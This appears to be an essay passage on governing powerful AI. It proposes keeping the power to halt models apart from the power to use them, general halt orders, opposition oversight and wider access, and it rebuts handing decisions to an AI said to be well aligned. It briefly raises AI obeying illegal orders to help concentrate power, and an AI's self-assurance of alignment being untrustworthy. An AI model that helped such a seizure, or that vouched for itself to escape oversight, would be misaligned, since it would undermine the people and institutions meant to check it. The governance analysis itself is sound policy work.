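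He worries that it isn't safe to entrust AI fully to either governments or companies. Chan and colleagues warn that a leader who automated the work of the state would need fewer people's cooperation to seize power. Soldiers and officials can refuse an illegal order, but an AI might obey it.

Several rules would make abuse harder:

- **Keep the power to stop AI separate from the power to use it.** An agency that can halt a model but cannot run, copy or buy it gains little by halting it. State control puts both powers in the same hands. The present American arrangement also does badly here, because the National Security Agency runs classified tests on new models and has an obvious use for their hacking abilities.
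- **Make every order general.** An order to halt should state a test that applies to all developers, so that an official cannot stop one company and spare another that has reached the same level.
- **Show the evidence to opponents.** A legislative committee that includes the opposition should see the secret reasons for an order within days.
- **Give other people capable AI too.** Amodei proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI used against them. For a model with dangerous abilities, this would have to mean supervised access.

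The same separation should apply inside companies. A chief executive who can approve the use of a model should not also be able to switch off the logs of what he asked it to do.

Parekh is more worried about rules that a few regulators and a few large developers write together, because such rules tend to keep the number of developers small. He would rather spread decisions among many governments, companies and individuals. That is a good principle for ordinary AI, where one user's mistake harms few people, but one careless owner of a superintelligence could harm everyone. Since wide ownership would leave the outcome to the least careful owner, it would be safer to spread the power to object and to inspect.

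Parekh also describes a more radical answer, in which people let a well-aligned AI decide because it would decide better. Someone would first have to establish that the AI was well aligned, and its own assurance would be worthless as evidence. People would therefore still have to settle who should oversee it before they could safely hand over control.
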